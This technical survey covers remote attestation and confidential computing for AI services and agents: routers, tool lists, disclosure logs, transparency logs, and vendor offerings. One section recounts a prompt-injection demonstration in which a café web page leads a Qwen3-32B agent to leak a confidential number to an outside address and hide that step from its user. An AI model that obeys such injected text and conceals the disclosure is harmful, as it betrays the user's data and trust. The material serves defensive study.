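Another danger, shown in the paper's sample chat, is that a user who takes the agent's word could miss a difference between the visible and signed answers. The user asks whether to put $20,000 into a new crypto token, and the agent says that its exact answer is in the signed evidence. In the printed chat, though, the visible answer is worded differently from the start of the signed one. This may be an editing mistake.

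### Attesting the route to an outside model

Agents often reach outside models through a router, a gateway that holds accounts with several providers and forwards each request to one of them. An ordinary router decrypts everything it forwards. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest router operator can use this access to alter a command that the model wants a coding agent to run, or to replace a software package with a malicious one that has a similar name. The operator can limit these changes to cases where a chosen keyword appears, which makes the attack hard for auditors to find. The operator can also collect passwords and keys.

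The AEGIS router uses a Nitro Enclave only for the code that handles decrypted text. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine. A small program on the client's computer checks the enclave's evidence and sends nothing until the check succeeds. The operator's machine can then specify which provider to use, but only by name. The enclave looks up the address in a list that is part of its measured image, then forwards the request text and returns the provider's answer, both unchanged.

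The order of these steps protects the prompt. According to Xie and colleagues, clients of earlier attested gateways verify the service only after they have sent it their text. The closest open-source gateway, from OpenGradient, covers more providers and issues signed receipts, but it also runs much more code in the enclave. By the same count, it has 10,434 lines and AEGIS has 1,236. (A narrower count of AEGIS's relay gives 851.)

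The researchers planted ten flaws in the code to test whether anyone could realistically review a codebase this small. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and an operator hiding a backdoor would probably disguise it more carefully.

AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 ms to a small request, and the same relay without an enclave would add 3.7 ms. A 4 MB request takes 183 ms longer.

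AEGIS assumes that the provider and its model are honest. It shows that the request reached the provider unaltered, but the provider could still answer with a cheaper model. If the summariser used an outside model, its operator could no longer claim that the weights match a published hash, only that the service requests a named model from a named provider. The operator's claim that the service keeps nothing afterwards would also depend on what the provider stores.

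The router's operator can also see the size and timing of each encrypted message, and Xie and colleagues cite research showing that text can be reconstructed from such patterns. If the next machine on the route were itself attested, the router could check its attestation evidence before forwarding anything, but the prototype doesn't do this.

### When an attested agent can silently gain tools

Many agents discover their tools while running, through interfaces such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a server list its tools for an agent. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, argues that attestation misses new tools because adding one doesn't change the agent's program. In Zhou's example, an agent certified to write code and run tests adds a web browser from a plug-in marketplace, and its certificate remains valid.

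Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's full tool list in its certificate. Whenever the agent requests access to something, a checker recomputes the hash and refuses the request if it doesn't match the certificate. For open-source tools, the list includes a hash of the source code. For closed-source tools, the list includes only a hash of the public description (name, version and interface), so the tool's owner can change its behaviour without changing the hash. The checker also needs an accurate report of the agent's current tools. If the operator is the adversary, that report should come from measured software, so Zhou's scheme would still benefit from a TEE.

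The argument holds for an agent whose measurement covers only its program, but not if the measurement also covers the tool list and the program blocks all other tools. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) suggests fixing the tools when a session starts and including them in the enclave's measurement. One hardware report could then show that the listed tools had not changed since someone signed them, and that the agent could use no others during the session.

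*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that lets agents have different tools and includes each agent's permissions in the attestation evidence. Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, on an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100. The agents have no network access of their own. An orchestrator, which the processor protects from the agents, checks every tool call against a written policy. In the sample application, one agent's policy allows a function called `market_data` and messages to one other agent.

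Omega gives each agent an attested identity that combines its code, model, adapters and policy. Measuring all of this for every request would be slow, so Omega splits the work:

- When a user first connects, the processor signs a report on the platform. The report includes the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's own report, and a hash of a key for the connection.
- When someone first uses an application, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy, and stores the results in protected memory.
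- After each request, Omega measures the input, the result and any policy the user supplied. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce in one report.

If the operator allows another tool, the policy's hash changes, and a customer's software can detect the change. But the sample policy identifies the tool only by name, and Bodea and colleagues don't try to defend against components compromised after validation. They also exclude physical attacks, which matter if the operator owns the machine.

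Even a measured list can leave an agent with more abilities than a customer would expect from reading it.

| How the agent gains an ability | Does the evidence change? |
|---|---|
| Its program accepts any tool it finds through MCP | No |
| The operator adds a tool to a list fixed in the start-up measurement | Yes |
| The operator changes a policy that Omega measures | Yes |
| A listed tool, such as a command shell, can run any program | No |
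| The owner of a listed remote tool changes what it does | No |
| The agent asks another agent that has the tool | Only if the evidence covers the other agent |

Attestation is largely unsolved when agents delegate to other agents. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI does not recheck agents that a request reaches later, in another office or organisation. Forough and colleagues list evidence for chains of agents as an open problem. Zhou adds that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain undermines everything after it, because later agents may correctly process false input.

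### Logging what leaves through an approved tool

An agent can also misuse a tool it is allowed to use. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen3-32B. A user gave the agent a made-up confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained instructions to open a "verification" address that included the number and not to mention this step. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours. This kind of attack, which hides instructions in material the model reads, is called prompt injection. The agent used the same page-fetching tool throughout, so a measured tool list would not have revealed the attack.

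The monitor from Li and colleagues looks for actions that don't fit an agent's authorised job. CORDE instead logs every disclosure before it happens, under a rule called "confine or declare":

1. The agent's software writes a record of whose data it is, the exact contents, the recipient and the reason.
2. It sends the record to a ledger, a log service that runs in a separate TEE.
3. The ledger gives the record the next number in that user's sequence, adds it permanently to the log and confirms.
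4. The software then releases the data, once, to the recipient named in the record. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.
5. It treats the tool's reply as the user's data too, so passing that on requires another record.

In the café demonstration, CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find the full address in the log, including the reference number. The recorded reason was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit any tool call, so users have to read the contents.

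The user then reported the incident without revealing the number. A second agent inside the confidential virtual machine read the saved conversation and traced the leak to the café's page. It sent the provider a report that left out the number, and CORDE logged this report too.

The log is useful only if the user reads the same one that the service writes to. The ledger creates a key pair inside its TEE, and the public key serves as the log's identity. Each machine that runs the model is tied to one key. Users check this key through attested TLS before they send any data and later use it to verify the records, so records from a second, sanitized log would fail verification.

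The ledger signs the user's nonce together with the number of the latest record so that the user can detect missing records. If that number is 14, the user should receive valid records 1 to 14. If too many of the ledger's machines crash, the ledger can lose its keys, making the records unreadable. The user then sees an error but may be unable to tell whether it resulted from an accident or a cover-up.

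Shiina and colleagues measured the delay on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Over 723 tasks, logging raised the average time per task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 tool requests that reached the simulated services matched records in the log.

The percentage is small partly because the agent made only about one tool call every eight seconds, and each record took about 43 ms. Recording would slow an agent that made a call every second by about 4%.

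Besides trusting vLLM, CORDE assumes that the hardware is secure and that the login system identifies users correctly. It does not cover leaks through timing or what recipients later do with the data. Its most debatable assumption is still that the provider won't cheat in ways users could detect. A provider could encrypt a contract so that only it can read the result, or hide the contract's terms in an ordinary-looking search query. The log would record exactly what was sent, but the user might not recognise the contract in it. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid these tricks too, because the records remain available for later scrutiny.

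This assumption may suit a company with a reputation to protect, but it is weak for the summariser, whose operator is the adversary. A reviewer can check the measured code for a routine that disguises contracts. But the operator could use secret instructions to make the model hide contract terms in its searches, and neither the code nor the tool list would show this. An auditor should therefore read the secret instructions before approving an agent with a web search, and the evidence should include their hash so that the operator can't replace them afterwards.

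## What operators publish and what outsiders can check today

The hardware's report on the summariser contains a launch measurement, which on an AMD or Intel processor is 48 bytes long and prints as 96 letters and digits. Nobody can tell from those characters whether the program keeps contracts. Someone first has to connect them to software that a person has read. Suppose the operator is about to release version 3. The full procedure would go like this:

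1. The operator publishes the source code, with the instructions and settings.
2. It publishes a build recipe that turns the source into exactly the same disk image on anyone's computer.
3. It works out the measurement that the hardware will report for this image, and publishes it as the reference value.
4. It enters the reference value in a transparency log.
5. A reviewer who doesn't work for the operator reads the code and reports which of the claimed limits it enforces.

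The operator can skip any of these steps and still produce valid evidence, but customers lose something each time.

| Missing step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Source code | Reviewers have to work from machine code, which is slow and makes hidden functions easy to miss |
| Reproducible build | The operator can publish harmless source code and run a different program |
| Published reference value | The customer's software has nothing to compare with the evidence |
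| Transparency log | The operator can approve a special version for one customer without anyone else finding out |
| Review | Customers know exactly which program is running, but not whether it keeps their contracts |

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source always gives the same bytes. Most builds aren't, usually because the compiler writes the date or a folder name into the program, the packaging tool adds files in whatever order the disk returns them, or the build script fetches the latest version of some library. Any resulting difference in the bytes changes the measurement completely. An outsider who builds the same source and gets a different measurement can't tell whether the cause is a harmless difference, such as a timestamp, or a backdoor.

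To make the build reproducible, the operator sets the date to a constant, sorts the files, and identifies every library and the compiler by hash. The audit firm can then repeat the build on its own computer. The firm also needs to know how the virtual machine is configured, because the configuration can affect the launch measurement, as the number of virtual processors does on SEV-SNP.

Outsiders will probably be unable to check every part of an AI service by rebuilding it from source. GPU makers distribute some of their libraries only as compiled binaries, so the operator can fix the version by hash, but no outsider can rebuild it. Customers of a service on NVIDIA hardware already trust NVIDIA's firmware and would also have to trust these libraries.

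A matching build also doesn't show that the build tools are trustworthy. If the compiler inserts a backdoor, everyone who uses that compiler gets the same backdoored bytes, so the comparison passes.

### Transparency logs

A web page can show different reference values to different visitors. The operator could give one law firm the value for a version that saves the firm's contracts and give everyone else the value for one that doesn't, and the firm's check would still pass. A transparency log for releases, which is different from CORDE's log of disclosures, is meant to ensure that everyone sees the same list.

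Such a log usually arranges its entries in a hash tree, like the one dm-verity uses for disk blocks. If h₁ to h₈ are the hashes of eight releases, the root is:

root = H( H( H(h₁ || h₂) || H(h₃ || h₄) ) || H( H(h₅ || h₆) || H(h₇ || h₈) ) )

The log signs the root. To prove that release 3 is in the log, it sends the customer's software three hashes: h₄, the joint hash of releases 1 and 2, and the joint hash of releases 5 to 8. The software combines them with h₃ and checks that the result is the signed root. The proof stays short as the log grows. With a million entries it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that today's tree still contains yesterday's entries unchanged, so the log can't drop a release without detection.

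The company that runs the log could still keep two trees and show one only to the law firm, and both would produce valid proofs. The firm can detect this by comparing its signed root with the root others received, so someone independent has to collect and compare roots.

A log also doesn't stop a bad release. The operator could log a version 4 that saves contracts and start serving it a minute later. The entry would remain as evidence, which may deter an operator with a reputation to lose. But if the entry is only a hash and the operator never releases the software behind it, outsiders will know only that a version 4 existed.

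Anonymous requests make it harder to single out one customer. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for confidential AI services and compares it with existing ones, says Apple's system sends requests through a relay run by another company. The relay hides the user's internet address, so Apple can't easily direct a chosen person to a special machine. Hiding the address wouldn't help much against a program that looks for a company's name in the contract itself, and only someone who reads the code could rule out such a program.

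### What outside reviewers have found

A system can have a serious flaw even when its hashes match. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's Private Processing left environment variables unmeasured, which could have let an insider load an extra library. Neither a reproducible build nor a log would have exposed the flaw, because an outsider could have rebuilt the image, found its reference value in a log and matched it with the evidence while that library was running.

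NCC Group's finding about unneeded network interfaces also concerned the set-up around the program, so a review of the summariser should cover the virtual machine's configuration and start-up process as well as the source code.

A useful report on such a review would include the exact measurement it applies to, the claims the reviewer examined, the parts they skipped, and who paid for the review. Without the measurement, customers can't tell whether the review covers the version they are using. Meta, for example, fixed most of the critical flaws before launch, so customers can learn little about the current system from findings on an earlier version.

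Certificates of general good practice can't replace evidence that connects a measurement to a program. For example, Tinfoil advertises compliance with SOC 2, a standard under which accountants examine how a company manages security, such as who has access to its systems. Such compliance is still worth knowing about when assessing a supplier.

### What existing services let outsiders check

*OpenPcc* grades several designs on seven properties, using only what their makers have published. The table gives its grades for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles the harder requests from Apple Intelligence; Google's Private AI Compute; a design that Anthropic published in 2025; and the paper's own system, also called OpenPcc, which received full marks.

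| Property | Apple | Google | Anthropic's design | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the machine that runs the model can read the request | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| No user data remains after the request | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Outsiders can rebuild the software | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Requests carry nothing that identifies the user | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remote attestation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
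| Someone other than the operator vouches for the hardware | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs on hardware that anyone can buy | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The paper's text contradicts two of these grades. According to the text, all three companies' designs include remote attestation, but the table marks it as absent from Anthropic's. Google is also criticized in the text, like Apple, for controlling the hardware root of trust behind its own service, but the table gives Google a "yes" for separation. Google's design combines AMD processors with Google's own AI chips, so "partly" might be the fairest grade.

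The "yes" grades for keeping no data also need careful reading. *OpenPcc* itself calls such promises "policy claims unless an outside party can rebuild the running binary". By that argument, Google has described a way to delete user data, but nobody outside Google can confirm that its machines do so.

**Apple** publishes the software images that its servers run and records them in a transparency log. Outsiders can confirm which image is running and inspect its contents, but they can't rebuild it because Apple withholds the build process and a substantial part of the source code. The evidence also depends on Apple's own chips and certificate authority. That may be acceptable to a user who worries about intruders or a rogue employee, but a user who suspects Apple itself would still have to trust Apple.

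**Google** publishes neither the source code nor the images, according to *OpenPcc*. If the evidence matches a reference value from Google, the customer learns that the machine runs software that Google approved, but cannot find out what the software does.

**WhatsApp's Private Processing** is not in the comparison. It does the job closest to the illustrative summariser's, and its outside reviews are unusually informative.

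Tinfoil is the most open of these commercial services. It reports that it publishes all its inference and security code, and argues that this makes it easier to give users something they can verify (Tinfoil, 2025). It also serves public models, so customers can recompute a model's root hash themselves.

Even the operator of an open service needs to define precisely what it promises. Tinfoil promises "provable zero data access and zero data retention" for a chat product that syncs across devices and can search the web. The promise might hold for stored chats if, for example, only the user has the key to them. But a web search has to send some words to a search engine, and a reviewer would want to know whether the promise covers them.

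**OpenPcc** is a prototype with published code, not a commercial service. It serves Llama 3 8B from an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100, so the operator, Intel and NVIDIA are separate parties. Its program is supposed to wipe everything derived from a request, including cached intermediate results, before the response leaves the machine. This is close to the summariser's memory claim but stricter about timing. The OpenPcc paper reports that the added work per request is a single-digit percentage of the GPU's processing time. Attestation adds a few milliseconds when the system reuses each signed result for a reasonable period.

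None of the seven properties covers which model answers, what tools it has or how long its output can be. A service could fully satisfy all seven and still replace its model with a cheaper one if the weights were outside the measured software. These systems are mainly designed to keep users' data secret, so their makers have had less reason to prove the other limits.

### Anthropic's design paper

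*Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025) is a design document by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company. *OpenPcc* found no accompanying source code or binaries.

The paper requires that the model's owner be able to confirm which program handles the weights and audit where the weights go. It treats the user's equivalent ability to verify the program and trace their data as an optional benefit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that, without it, the user has to trust the model's owner. In the summariser's case, that owner is the operator whose claims are in question, so a service could follow the paper's mandatory principles and still leave the summariser's customers with only the operator's word.

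The audit that protects the weights could also serve users. The paper cites a RAND report that recommends running only prespecified, audited and signed code for models with dangerous capabilities, so that the weights can't leak. An auditor who traces where that code can send the weights already reads most of the code that handles users' documents. Checking where the documents go would take extra work, but the operator would already have given the auditor access.

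Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a product for business customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the stored data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends alerts directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the content. Anthropic doesn't charge for the product, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and traffic. The product was in beta by late November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report.

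This moves the stored data out of Anthropic's hands, which is an improvement for a bank or a hospital. It does not by itself prove what Anthropic's machines do with a prompt while the model processes it. Anthropic would need something like the system in its 2025 paper to prove that.

### OpenAI's Private Intelligence

OpenAI sells Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse without letting staff read customers' data, and Private Inference, which is meant to keep the data from OpenAI while the model runs. Remote attestation therefore matters most for Private Inference.

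OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) explains the reason for Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's existing checks look at one interaction at a time, but some misuse shows up only across several, so the new system looks for patterns across related interactions. The content is stored either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but not the text.

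That announcement doesn't mention attestation or trusted hardware. Automated systems have to read the text to judge it, so customers must trust OpenAI about where this happens and what leaves the machine. Measured code could settle what leaves the machine. An alert with, say, 20 categories and 5 levels of severity has 100 possible values and carries under 7 bits of information, which is too little to reveal a contract. But a dishonest program could spell out about 1,600 characters in 2,000 alerts, so the code should also limit how many it sends.

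OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. OpenAI's *Your data*, its guide for developers, now refers readers to Appendix A of a "Private Safety Processing technical whitepaper", so the paper exists. The guide cites it on data retention, not on attestation. The guide itself describes six arrangements:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI or the customer keeps |
|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI may keep prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days |
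| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Customer content stays out of those logs, apart from images and files in rare cases, but features that store data can still keep it |
| Zero Data Retention | Customer content stays out of those logs, and OpenAI overrides requests to store responses, with some exceptions |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer keeps the content in its own storage for automated monitoring |
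| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI keeps encrypted logs, which staff don't review unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it |

Despite its name, OpenAI's Zero Data Retention allows some data to be kept. Prompt caching may leave encrypted intermediate results on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and says the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI discloses both exceptions, but the summariser's claim that it "keeps nothing derived from the document" would be false for a service with that cache. OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for Zero Data Retention for a particular customer, after written notice. With attested settings, the customer's software could detect such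 a change in the evidence without relying on the notice.

Private Inference is newer. OpenAI presented it at its DevDay conference on 29 September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of customers on 25 November. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's product page describes confidential computing combined with strict, verifiable controls. OpenAI calls the machines it runs on "attested confidential environments" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The company is still acquiring computing capacity for a wider release and has given no date.

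OpenAI has said that it uses attestation, but outsiders have nothing to check yet. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported on 26 November that OpenAI had not disclosed how the system works or who was testing it. Customers in the trial may know more. For anyone else to verify the service, OpenAI would have to publish reference values, say which company's hardware signs the evidence, and provide either the software or a reviewer's report on it. Customers who want to verify which model answers would also need the evidence to include a hash of the weights, which the term "attested confidential environments" doesn't imply.

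### Updates and withdrawn versions

Any change to measured software needs a new reference value. Operators of AI services change their software often, and they can't always wait for a reviewer. Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, lists software updates among the open challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about privacy technology and AI safeguards.

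If the summariser's operator wants to replace version 3 with version 4, the audit firm first rebuilds and reviews version 4, and the operator enters it in the log. Customers' software then needs the new reference value before the first machine restarts with version 4, or it will reject that machine even though it is running approved code. While the operator updates its machines one at a time, customers accept both versions. Once the last machine has been updated, they should stop accepting version 3.

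The last step, removing old versions from the accepted list, is easy to neglect because skipping it causes no visible failure. But the operator chooses which accepted version to run, so a dishonest operator can go back to the one with the most useful flaw. If the operator releases a version every two weeks and each stays on the list for a year, customers accept 26 versions at once. If each has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%. With only two accepted versions, it is about 4%. Successive versions share most of their code, so their flaws aren't independent and 41% is probably too high. However, attackers have had longer to study the old versions, and they can use the notes published with security fixes to find flaws in them.

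Separate lists of approved values for each component make this worse. A verifier that accepts any of 5 firmware versions, 4 kernels, 6 builds of the summariser and 3 settings files accepts 360 combinations, and the audit firm may have tested only 6 of them. It is safer to approve whole releases, each with one value for every component.

To withdraw version 3, the audit firm has to publish a new signed statement, because the log is append-only and the operator can't delete the version's entry. A dishonest operator might stop that statement from reaching a customer, whose software would go on accepting version 3. To prevent this, the list of accepted versions can carry an expiry date, after which the customer's software refuses to connect until it has a new list. If a key broker releases the model's key to attested machines, it should stop releasing the key to machines running version 3 on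 the day the version is withdrawn.

Some verifiers don't use lists and accept any image that carries the right signature. This works well for the hospital that runs its own software on a rented server, because the hospital holds the signing key. If the summariser's operator held the key, it could approve its own future versions, including one that saves contracts. Either the audit firm should hold the key, or the firm and the operator should both have to sign.

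Urgent security fixes are the hardest case. If someone discovers a vulnerability in the kernel, the operator may have a patch within hours, but a review could take days. In the meantime, customers can stop using the service, keep using a version that attackers know how to break into, or accept a patch that nobody independent has read. One compromise would be to accept an unreviewed patch for 72 hours if it is in the log and its source is available to the audit firm. There should be a limit on how often the operator can do this, because otherwise it could call every release an emergency.

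Frequent releases are easier to review if reviewers read only the changes. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer needs 200 hours for a service of 40,000 lines but only two and a half for a change of 500 lines. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, though, because a one-word change that turns on a shared cache would make the memory claim false.

### Secret code and trusted auditors

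In 2025, Tinfoil asked whether OpenAI or Anthropic would be willing to open-source their code to provide private chats. The question is fair, though Tinfoil has an interest in it because it sells an open service. A large lab's inference code may contain years of work on speed and cost. Publishing safety filters would also make them easier to evade, because attackers could practise against a copy.

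An operator with such concerns can publish part of its software. The summariser's firewall rules, container policy and length limit could be public, while the code that runs the model stays secret. Customers could then check the limits that the public part imposes on the secret code, such as the ban on outbound connections. The memory claim is harder to check, because the secret code handles the contract and could later send the operator a copy hidden in an ordinary-looking reply. The public part could restart the secret part after every request to clear its memory, but loading a large model can take minutes, so someone outside the company has to read the secret code instead.

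Operators can also publish software images without all the source, as Apple does. Outside researchers can then keep the images and look for faults without the operator's permission. But competitors can study the images too, and review is much slower than it would be with all the source.

The other compromise is a trusted auditor, which is what the summariser uses. To be worth relying on, the audit firm has to do more than read what the operator sends:

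1. It receives the complete source under a duty of confidentiality and builds the image on its own computers. If it accepted a finished image from the operator, it might be reading the source of a different program.
2. It computes the root hash from the actual weights. There is little to learn from reading weights, so it tests the model instead.
3. It checks each claimed limit against the code and the settings, and tries to break the limit without changing the evidence.
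4. It signs a statement that names the measurement, the limits it confirmed and an expiry date, and enters the statement in a public log.

Customers then compare the running service with the measurement in that statement. If the operator later swaps in another program, the evidence changes, which is the main advantage over an ordinary confidential audit.

Customers still can't check the auditor's judgement. The operator usually pays the auditor, and a firm that depends on one large client may be slow to withdraw a certificate. Customers could ask for a second firm, or a regulator could choose the auditor and charge the operator. An auditor might also miss a well-hidden backdoor, and if the code is secret, outsiders can't inspect it to find the backdoor later. The operator should therefore publish as much of the code as it can, starting with the parts that handle documents and enforce the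 limits.

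## Checking the evidence, at connection and afterwards

The audit firm's statement gives customers a measurement to look for. The customers' software has to compare it with the evidence before sending a contract, since rejecting the evidence later can't undo the disclosure.

Suppose the summariser runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with one NVIDIA GPU. A verifier program on the customer's computer would follow these steps:

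1. Send a new nonce and check that the signed report contains it. Without this step, the operator could present a report it had saved before changing the software.
2. Check the report's signature and follow the certificates up to AMD's root key. A verifier that skipped this would accept a report that the operator had typed out itself.
3. Check that AMD hasn't revoked any of the certificates and that the firmware is no older than a set minimum. Otherwise the verifier would accept reports signed with a leaked key, or from a machine with firmware that attackers know how to break.
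4. Reject any machine in debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Debug mode has its own field in the report, so every measurement can match while it is on.
5. Compare every measurement with its reference value. A verifier that looked only at the launch measurement would miss a changed container policy.
6. Make the same checks on the GPU's evidence. Otherwise the approved program could be sending contracts to a device that imitates a GPU.
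7. Confirm that the report contains the key of the current connection. If it doesn't, the report may come from another machine.

The program sends the contract only if every check passes.

Expiry dates can't replace the revocation check. In a sample result from Intel, the GPU's own certificates expire on 31 December 9999, so a verifier that skipped that check would trust a compromised GPU indefinitely.

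Prem, a company that sells confidential AI services, documents some less obvious mistakes. One function in its verifier only fetches the evidence, and a developer could mistake a successful fetch for a pass. The verifier also rejects duplicate GPU identities. Without that check, an operator could present one genuine GPU's report eight times.

### Attested TLS and relayed evidence

A nonce alone doesn't stop an operator from relaying another machine's report. Suppose machine A runs the approved summariser and machine B saves every contract. The customer connects to B, which passes the nonce to A and returns A's genuine report. The customer's software accepts the report and sends B the contract. B keeps a copy, forwards the contract to A and returns A's summary. As *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out, a client may get the expected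 result even though the request is no longer confidential.

Attested TLS is meant to prevent this. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, uses certificates that show who controls a domain name. They don't help here because the operator controls the name and can use it for both machines.

In a common form of attested TLS, software inside the TEE generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key in the report's field for caller-supplied data. On AMD and Intel processors this field holds 64 bytes, enough for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash. The client checks that the server it is connected to holds the matching private key. B can still forward A's report but can't prove that it holds A's private key.

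This protection fails if A's private key leaks. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes this problem in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system. Cocos AI's evidence covered the server's temporary key but not the connection, so anyone who extracted the key could impersonate the attested machine. An attacker could extract the key through physical access or side channels, such as timing differences that reveal secrets.

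Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), who found the flaw, consider it general. Their *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* examines seven ways to tie evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and found all seven insecure. They list Meta's AI system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast as still vulnerable. Their document is a working draft, but the paper it is based on has passed peer review.

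They recommend sending the evidence after the handshake, when it can cover a secret shared only by the two ends of that connection. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this. In March 2026, slides by Sardar (2026) listed no known attacks on this approach in general, but that does not prove that none exist. At a meeting recorded in IETF's *SEAT*, a participant worried that an application might start using the connection before the attestation result arrives. The customer's software has to prevent that by holding the contract back until the result arrives.

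*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the key can leak only through a physical attack, so it proposes proving that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation. Such proof wouldn't reassure the summariser's customers if the machine belongs to the operator they suspect.

The operator may not need a physical attack, because it wrote the software that generates the key. Sardar and colleagues note that AMD's firmware signs whatever value the software puts in the field, without checking how the software made the key or who else has it. The operator could build a key pair into the software and keep a copy. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that the software generates a new key at start-up, uses good random numbers and never exports the private key.

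### Cohere's flows on AMD and Intel

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, documents AMD and Intel versions of these checks for its Model Vault Encrypted service. The service runs models in confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, and Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes it as a beta.

Customers can't call the service directly. According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, they run a program called the Cohere OHTTP proxy on their own computers. The proxy checks the evidence, then uses the Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) protocol to encrypt each request with a public key created inside the TEE. A machine that relayed the traffic couldn't decrypt the requests, because the private key stays inside attested machines.

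Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a background-check flow for AMD, in which the proxy appraises the evidence itself, and a passport flow for Intel, in which the proxy accepts a signed result.

| Step | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The proxy sends a nonce to the virtual machine | Intel Trust Authority, Intel's appraisal service, sends the nonce |
| Processor evidence | The proxy checks it against AMD's certificates | Intel's service checks it |
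| GPU evidence | The proxy sends it to NVIDIA's service | Intel's service normally forwards it to NVIDIA's |
| Reference values | The proxy downloads a signed policy, recorded in a public log | Intel's service uses a policy registered with it |
| Result | The proxy makes its own decision | Intel's service issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes |
| Connection key | The proxy checks that the evidence covers the OHTTP key | The proxy checks that the token covers the OHTTP key |

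On AMD, a nonce from an earlier exchange causes a rejection. On Intel, the proxy relies on the token's expiry time instead of sending its own nonce to the machine.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists what to compare on Microsoft Azure, where AMD's launch measurement identifies only the firmware that runs a virtual TPM. The TPM's registers record the rest, including the kernel in PCR4, the container policy in PCR8 and the root hash of the file system in PCR9.

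The handling of old firmware can also differ between the two platforms. On AMD, the firmware has to meet the policy's minimum version. On Intel, an "OutOfDate" status produces a warning and may still pass, so a cautious customer should read the security advisories listed with that status.

Cohere runs several copies of a service behind one address. Its *Encryption & Key Management* says a virtual machine shares its OHTTP keys only with others that have passed attestation, so that any of them can decrypt a request. So a customer may check one machine and get an answer from another. The customer depends on the first machine's measured code to check the second properly, and a break-in at either could expose requests sent to either one. An auditor should therefore read the code that shares the keys.

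### Who should do the checking

A check run by the operator is least useful to a customer who suspects the operator. Cohere's web app displays a green shield with attestation details, but Cohere warns that nothing ties those details to the customer's connection. Cohere also hosts a proxy for demonstrations so customers don't have to run their own, but it acknowledges that customers who use it have to trust Cohere with the proxy.

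A client-side check avoids this, but the customer still needs trustworthy verifier software. Cohere and Prem each supply their own verifier. A dishonest operator could supply one that accepts everything, so someone independent should review it, and the customer should then pin the reviewed version. Cohere recommends pinning in production because its default download always fetches the latest release.

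Intel's service, rather than the operator, appraises the evidence. Customers of an Intel-based service already trust Intel's processors, so they don't have to trust another company. Intel also offers Faithful Verification, which gives customers evidence that each part of the appraisal service ran unmodified code in an SGX enclave. This would help expose a rogue employee who altered the service, but it offers less protection against Intel itself, because Intel makes the hardware that signs this evidence.

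An independent appraiser is only as useful as its policy. If Cohere registers the policy, a pass from Intel means only that the machine matches what Cohere registered. Intel's token contains the policy's hash, which customers can compare with a published one. The summariser's audit firm should write or approve the policy and publish its hash, so that the operator can't register a weaker one unnoticed.

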